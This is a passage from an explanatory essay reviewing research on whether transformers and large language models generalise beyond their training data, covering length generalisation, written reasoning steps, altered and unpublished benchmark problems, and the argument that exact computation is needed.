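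Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to make addition easier. They put a letter before each digit, using the same letter for digits in the same column, so that 54 + 37 became *a*5 *b*4 + *a*3 *b*7. The network could then match digits by letter instead of calculating their positions. They also had it write the answer from right to left, so that each carry depended only on the previous column. With both changes, networks trained on a little over 40 digits mostly solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries. With the letters alone, networks failed on such sums until the researchers added many long chains to the training data.

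These successes are stronger evidence for the conjecture than an explanation of known results would be, because the researchers used it to choose the changes. But they acknowledge that the conjecture does not predict how far a network will extend a task, and that failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists.

### From a conjecture to guarantees

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They considered an ideal learner that is given every input up to half a certain length and chooses almost the simplest transformer that fits them all. If the task can be expressed in C-RASP, a related programming language that works largely by counting symbols, then once that full length is large enough, the learner is also correct on the remaining inputs up to the full length. *Born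 a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains why transformers are likely to fail to generalise on other tasks. A transformer may be able to solve such a task at any one length, but it needs more or larger weights as the length grows, so a learner that favours simple solutions will choose one that works only for short inputs.

Tests on trained transformers have agreed with this fairly well. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers learned to recognise patterns in strings of up to 200 symbols. On strings of up to 500, they stayed accurate on the patterns that C-RASP can express and became steadily worse on the others.

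The theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be. Yang and colleagues proved that no general method can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for two-layer transformers. If the network stores its numbers with fixed precision, as real computers do, a sufficient length can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program. Both results concern the hardest cases, so they do not show how much training a simple task such as addition requires.

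Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, asked whether it is better to add more training examples or to make them longer. Consider the rule "answer yes once the input has contained ten ones". On inputs of nine bits, it gives the same answers as "always say no", so no number of such examples can teach it. At ten bits, only one random input in 1,024 contains ten ones. At twenty bits, about 59% contain at least ten. In their formula, the possible error on long inputs is proportional to

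$$\frac{1}{N\,a}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $a$, in this illustration, is the share that contain at least ten ones. Doubling the length from ten to twenty therefore helps as much as having 600 times as many examples. Further increases help much less, because $a$ cannot exceed 1. The formula assumes an idealised learner and random inputs, but their experiments also found that a few long examples could be better than many short ones.

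### Two repeating patterns at once

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, tested new combinations and a new range of lengths on one task. The network received two repeating sequences of digits and had to add them place by place, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, adding 1, 2, 3 repeated to 1, 2 repeated gives 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. In training, the sequences repeated after 4 to 14 digits. The researchers left out all pairs in which both sequences repeated after 8 to 11 digits, but each of these lengths appeared in other pairs.

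A transformer got 94.7% right on pairs of lengths it had seen, 29.8% on the missing pairs and 22.6% when at least one length lay outside the training range. Going from three layers to seven raised accuracy to 57.2% on the missing pairs and 32.7% outside the range. Another experiment left a much smaller gap in the training data. Accuracy on the missing pairs rose from 29.8% to 56.5%, but outside the range it was almost unchanged at 22.7%. The network did better when a new pair had close neighbours in the training data, as one would expect if it relied on similarity rather than a rule.

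Liu and colleagues also argue mathematically that transformers cannot represent such rules. However, their argument covers only how the network encodes positions, and they acknowledge that it leaves out other parts, including attention. The poor results may instead arise because the distance between the digits to be added depends on the length of each sequence, so the task seems to need the arithmetic with positions that RASP-L excludes. Liu and colleagues also did not let the network output intermediate steps, such as its current place in each sequence, which may also have hurt the results.

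### Writing down the steps

A transformer performs a fixed number of operations before it produces each token, so it cannot work through arbitrarily long inputs internally. But it can write down a partial result and read it at the next step. Researchers call these written steps a *scratchpad* or *chain of thought*.

Parity, which is whether the number of 1s in an input is even or odd, extends the XOR rule that Gray used from three bits to any number. Networks that had to answer immediately did no better than chance on longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues instead had the network write "even" or "odd" after each 1. For 00110, it starts at even, changes to odd at the first 1 and returns to even at the second. Each step requires only the previous word and the position of the next 1. When letters marked the positions, all the networks trained on at least 40 bits made no errors on 50-bit inputs.

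The steps must suit the network, though. When Zhou and colleagues had networks write out steps for finding the most frequent symbol in a list, the networks did worse than those that gave only the answer. Networks could learn to extend this task to longer lists without the steps, and writing them out required a more complicated program than finding the answer did. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes another approach, running the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. This also improved results on longer inputs.

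### Learning the steps from the final answer

In these experiments, the researchers wrote out the steps for the network to imitate. Large models also learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which may reward only the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves when this can work for a very simple transformer.

The network receives a jumbled list of links that form two chains of points, and a starting point in one of the chains. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward if that is the chain it started in. The efficient solution is to follow the links forward, but a network that moves back and forth within the right chain will also reach the end eventually and get the same reward.

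Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training leads to the efficient solution if a large enough share of the examples start near the end of a chain. The network then also follows longer stretches than those in its training examples. If every example starts far from the end, training has almost no effect, even if it runs for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

The reason is that an untrained network sometimes jumps to a distant point. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the probability of at least one jump and $q$ is the probability of success without one, the overall probability of success is

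$$S = (1-h)\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

Suppose the network has a one-in-five chance of jumping at each step and otherwise moves forward, so that $q = 1$. One step from the end, it succeeds 90% of the time. Twenty steps from the end, it avoids every jump only about 1% of the time and succeeds 50.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. A slightly better choice at one step then makes almost no difference to the reward, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. When the network starts near the end, the same improvement clearly raises the reward, and it also helps on long chains because every step is the same operation.

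The proof assumes a single layer, a simplified form of attention and an initial tendency to go forward. The researchers therefore also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model with about three billion weights, on sets of equations in which each variable depends on others. They sorted these problems by how much reasoning they required.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
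|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did far better at difficulty 15 after training only on easier problems than after training on that difficulty alone. Easy problems still helped when the researchers kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same, so variety alone does not explain the gain. The experiment differs from the theorem in two ways. The theorem describes a complete failure to learn, whereas the model reached 52.9% accuracy. The theorem also allows training on easy cases alone, but models trained only on very easy problems failed on the hard ones.

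### Is a long chain of familiar steps new?

Adding two numbers on paper involves only 200 different cases, since each column has one of 100 pairs of digits and either does or does not receive a carry. A learner that knows these cases and moves correctly from column to column can add numbers of any length. Written steps turn a sum unlike any in training into a series of small problems, each of which may have occurred many times. Solving the whole sum still counts as out-of-distribution generalisation, because the training distribution would never produce that sum, but solving the individual steps does not.

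Getting from one familiar step to the next is itself a task, and it becomes harder as the text grows because the network must find the right information among everything it has written. Errors also accumulate, so a network that gets 1% of its steps wrong will complete a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, review many studies in which accuracy in arithmetic, logic and planning fell sharply as the chain of reasoning grew longer.

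In theory, a transformer that writes down its steps can carry out any computation, but this only means that suitable weights exist. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of encoding positions, the known guarantees for longer inputs cover only problems in the much smaller class that transformers without written steps are already confined to. Obstacles include copying text that contains repeated symbols and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times.

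Kraus and colleagues' remedy is to give each storage place its own label and to record changes instead of values. Suppose a variable starts at 0, becomes 1 and then returns to 0. A network that reads the values 0, 1, 0 has to identify the last one. If it reads the changes "0 to 1" and "1 to 0" instead, it can count one change in each direction and conclude that the value is 0, without knowing which change came last. Kraus and colleagues proved that a transformer using this format can learn to extend any computation to longer chains, under idealised conditions and with a supply of labels that grows with the problem. Similar formats improved the answers of existing language models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

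A network can also extend its own training range. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), networks trained on short chains were nearly perfect on much longer ones for one family of tasks, but for another they succeeded only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. For the harder family, the researchers had the network solve problems twice as long as those it had trained on, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process. After several rounds, it did as well as on the easier family.

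Another method avoids long texts. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes networks that solved Sudoku puzzles in segments, passing a summary from each segment to the next. The segments stayed about as long as in training, while the total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. The paper calls this "significantly simpler than length generalization", which is fair because the network never had to read a longer text than in training. However, its summaries had to keep everything the next segment would need, no matter how many segments came before.

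## Large models on altered and unpublished problems

Gray knew exactly what the small transformers had been trained on when one entry of the XOR rule was left out, but outsiders cannot know this about the leading language models, whose training text is secret. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that this secrecy prevents anyone from measuring precisely how far a question is from a model's training data. Publishing the text would solve only part of the problem. A search can find copies of a question, but the training text may also include the same question with other names, or the method in a textbook, and how similar these are to the question depends on which features are compared.

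To test whether a model is recalling answers, some researchers alter a familiar problem so that the well-known answer becomes wrong, then compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. If the versions are equally hard, a drop in accuracy means that the model relied partly on the familiar one. Equal accuracy is harder to interpret, because the altered version may also have been in the training text. Other researchers use problems whose answers nobody has published. A model cannot recall such an answer, though it may have seen the method many times.

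### Sums in base nine

Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries at nine instead of ten. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses the example 27 + 62, which is 89 in ordinary arithmetic. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. Someone who knows the procedure for addition has to change only the number at which a column carries, whereas someone who has memorised common sums will say 89.

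In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made changes of this kind to eleven tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The models had to run programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and find chords on a retuned guitar. To check that a model had understood the change, the researchers also asked an easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks. The models still did much worse on the altered tasks, and in arithmetic some fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

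All four models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these appear far more often in text. As the numbers grew longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the others. Sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap without closing it. On most altered tasks, however, the models did better than chance, and models that were better at the ordinary version of a task were usually better at the altered version too. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models combined some transferable ability with memorised procedures.

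Wu and colleagues also discussed several objections. The altered tasks may simply be harder, since base 11 needs an extra digit and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. People might also do worse in an unfamiliar base. The researchers expected people to succeed given enough time, but did not test anyone.

*Executable Counterfactuals* objects that a change of base only requires a model to apply a stated condition. It is harder to infer a hidden quantity from what happened and then work out what would have happened otherwise. On school-style problems, GPT-4o was right 93.1% of the time when it only had to apply a change, and 68.6% when it also had to infer a hidden quantity. The base-9 test therefore shows little about hypothetical reasoning in general, but it still reasonably tests whether a model can apply a rule under a new condition.

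These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gave the same kind of addition prompt to small models trained to write out their reasoning. In one response, a model adds 66 and 50 in base 7. It works out that 6 + 5 is eleven, or one seven and four left over, writes 146, and confirms the answer by converting all three numbers to base 10. The model is visibly carrying out the procedure here, though a single response can't show how accurate it is overall.

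### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates in which the names and numbers could be changed. They generated fifty versions of each question, which made fifty tests of 100 questions each.

Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions of the questions than on the originals, perhaps because some of the originals were in their training text. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data.

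Part of their evidence is weak. They drew attention to how much each model's score varied across the fifty tests, with a gap between best and worst of over 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. But suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the numbers. Its score on a test of 100 questions then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.036$$

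or 3.6 points, and over fifty tests the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 16 points. Chance would produce a smaller gap if some questions were always easy and others always hard, but the variation alone does not show that the numbers mattered.

The drop from the original questions is better evidence, but it was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, so it looks more like a weakness of particular models than a limit on all of them. The irrelevant clauses caused the largest errors, but these errors are also the hardest to interpret. School problems rarely include details that don't matter, so a model might reasonably have learned from its training data to use every number it is given, and it could have this habit and still do the arithmetic correctly.

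### Written steps on unfamiliar operations

Zhao and colleagues tested whether written reasoning only reproduces familiar steps by training their own models, with up to three billion weights, on strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

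On combinations from training, the models were right every time. On a new combination of known operations, the complete solution was right 0.01% of the time. The separate scores for the steps and the answers suggest what went wrong:

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Intermediate step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except "move, move" | Move, move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Change letters, move | Move, change letters | 0% | 100% |

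The models seem to have applied the most similar combination from their training. In the second row they changed the letters first, as in training, so the intermediate string was wrong. The final answer was still right because the order doesn't affect it (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way). Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four.

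These failures are real, but the training was very narrow. A learner that sees only three combinations has little reason to treat the operations as interchangeable parts, much as Lake and Baroni's networks had little reason to treat "jump" like "walk" after seeing "jump" only on its own. When examples of the missing combination were added, making up only about 0.015% of the data, the models learned it quickly. In some of the other tests, an operation never appeared in training at all, so no learner could have known what to do.

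Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the same strings and found similar trends. This shows that narrow extra training can produce narrow behaviour in a larger model, but not how that model reasons about problems when it has to rely on its original, broad training.

They also offer a theorem as a foundation for their view. It puts an upper limit on a model's average error on test problems:

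$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error in training, $B$ is the largest possible error on one problem, $\Delta$ is the distance between the training and test distributions (from 0 to 1), $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the chance that the limit fails. The limit rises with $\Delta$, but the actual error does not have to. If the test problems could never have occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible error, so the theorem allows anything from total failure to perfect success.

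### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how current models handle small changes to a question. The researchers wrote 136 easy questions and three variants of each that need the same reasoning. Forty of the original questions are mathematical or symbolic, and many of the others are about images, such as counting objects or reading a chart. The models answered every question six times without tools. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each.

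| Model | Right on one try | All sixteen right | All sixteen right, mathematical and symbolic | All sixteen right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

These are the five best of 18 models, and they averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Some decline is inevitable, since one mistake makes the whole family count as wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were independent of each other, it would get all sixteen answers right for only about 70% of families. It did so for 92.4% because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

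A model can know a rule and still make a random error, but repeated failure on one of four closely related questions looks more like a gap in the rule. Among the twelve best models, most of the four-question families with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model answered the other three correctly on every try.

However, Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to misreading an image, for example by overlooking a partly hidden object. A model that counts perfectly will still give the wrong total if it misses an object. The mathematical and symbolic questions are a better test of rules, and the best models were almost completely reliable on them. But these models depended on reasoning before they answered. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on these questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision score hardly changed.

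The error that Wu and colleagues looked for still occurs. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked the change and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. These errors make up under 1% of all answers from the 18 models, though many of the questions have no familiar version for a model to solve instead.

The questions are also harder than a random sample of easy ones, because the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed. People without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and on 86 of 136 questions, all four people who tried the question got it right. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked the same person a question twice, so it is unknown how people would score on the stricter measure.

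### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Altered puzzles closely resemble well-known ones. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead collected 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers, as far as they knew, were not publicly available. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day, and specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. The researchers gave each problem once to each of five AI agents, language models with tools for tasks such as writing and running programs.

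| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The one problem GPT-6 Astra missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. The researchers initially marked several more of the model's answers wrong, but then found that the model was right and the experts' solutions contained errors. The model's solutions cost less than $3 each on average.

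Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. One problem concerns an object in four-dimensional spacetime that is related to a black hole. A published paper treats the five-dimensional case, but its answer does not help predict the four-dimensional one. An agent has to adapt the equations to four dimensions, then solve them numerically while taking care near points where they break down.

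Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. In another problem, Claude took its starting values from a related paper it had found online, although the question specified different ones. Without web search, Claude did not make this mistake. These errors are research-level versions of answering 89 in base 9. The strongest agent made almost none of them.

The models did well without web search, which suggests that they have memorised much of the physics literature. But they could not have answered from memory alone, because the experts had changed the problems. Using a general derivation with a new number of dimensions is much like using the rule "stem + *-ed*" with a new verb, so the successes are evidence that the agents can apply a known method well beyond the case in which it appeared.

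The researchers graded only the final numbers, so a flawed derivation could have passed if its result was right. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their own problems, so the solutions may have leaked. *PHYRD* (2026) describes a stricter design that requires a full derivation. Some of its tasks change a condition from a published paper, and the solver has to check whether the old relations still hold and find a new argument if they don't.

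### New proofs and new records

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution cannot have leaked into a model's training data. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents solved several important open problems in mathematics in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow and a long-standing conjecture about random networks. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical training.

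In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that the startup's system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has certified the proof and that human experts have understood it.

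The elliptic curve records set in the same months differ from the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, which settled a general statement, because the searches found better examples with a known method. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and its *rank* measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Whether ranks have any limit is still an open question.

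However, a proof can also combine known methods in a new way, and a system that checks its work does not need every attempt to succeed. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with 100 steps, in which half of all attempts at a step fail a check. If each step had an even chance of being right and the system had to get all 100 right in a single try, it would need about $2^{100}$ tries, a number with 31 digits. A system that keeps each step once it passes, and otherwise tries again up to twelve times, needs fewer than 200 attempts at individual steps on average and finishes correctly more than 95% of the time, as long as the check almost never accepts a wrong step.

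Lean can provide such a check for proofs, but it doesn't identify which valid steps are useful, and there are endlessly many that aren't. The model has to suggest promising steps, and it might choose them by their resemblance to proofs it has seen, while Lean enforces the rules. Proving a new theorem is therefore strong evidence of what the whole system can do, but weaker evidence that the model itself follows rules. The near-perfect scores on symbolic questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are less impressive as mathematics, but they are more informative about whether models follow rules because those models had no outside checker.

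### The argument from exactness

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) accept all these successes but make the strongest recent argument for scepticism. In *Exactness at Inference*, they propose that a system generalises beyond its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that produced the data, so a fit to the training examples, however accurate, is not enough.

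The simplest case is a network that learns $x^2$ from values of $x$ between −3 and 3. A common type of network can only join straight pieces. With enough data the pieces follow the curve closely, but beyond 3 the last piece continues roughly along the line $6x - 9$. That line gives 27 instead of 36 at $x = 6$, and 171 instead of 900 at $x = 30$. More examples between −3 and 3 do not help. The same type of network can learn $|x|$, which consists of two straight pieces, and then gets it right at any distance. Failure therefore depends both on distance and on whether the network can represent the rule exactly.

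Small errors can also grow when one approximate step feeds another. If each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and can double the error it receives, the total after $n$ steps may be as large as

$$\varepsilon\,(2^n - 1)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, an error too small to notice after one step could reach about 105 after twenty steps. If every step is exact, the total error stays at zero.

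Rocha and colleagues add that when current systems are exact, it is usually because people supplied the exact part. They allow a learned model to guide a search, provided the system executes the result exactly. On this view, a machine-checked proof meets their criterion because Lean, which people wrote, checks the logic. They also cite a comparison on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with hidden rules. Models that wrote a program and ran it did better at precise calculation and at combining concepts, while models that predicted the answer directly did better at fuzzier perceptual puzzles.

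In one of their own experiments, the researchers searched for a formula to fit 1,200 points from $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$. The search found exactly that formula, which also holds far from the data, where ordinary networks trained on the same points failed. This success depended on the sine function, which the researchers had supplied as one of the search's building blocks. When they removed it, the search returned a wrong formula.

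### How far exactness is needed

Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem, and there are several reasons to doubt that it settles the question for language models. They limit the claim about ever-growing errors to networks that output an unbounded number, whereas a language model chooses among tokens. If it always takes the most probable token, it writes the same digit whether that digit has a probability of 0.9 or 0.999, so a small internal error does not carry over to the next step. A sufficiently strange input can still make the model choose a wrong token, but experiments are needed to find out how strange the input has to be.

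Networks can also learn structure that nobody built into them. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied learned to use a trigonometric identity to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. This is only a partial counterexample, because the network never had to handle a number outside those 113.

Language models can also write the exact part themselves. The agents in *TheoPhysEval* wrote new programs, in a language people had built, for problems whose solutions were unpublished. By Rocha and colleagues' own criterion, a system that finds the right program and runs it has generalised, even if it found the program by resemblance to others.

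The criterion is also demanding. To refute it, Rocha and colleagues would want a system that relies on a fitted approximation and still agrees exactly with the true rule on inputs chosen to make it fail. High accuracy would not be enough. People would not pass such a test either, since they make mistakes in long sums and got about 9% of the original questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong. Yet hardly anyone thinks a mistake in a long sum shows that a person has no rule for addition.
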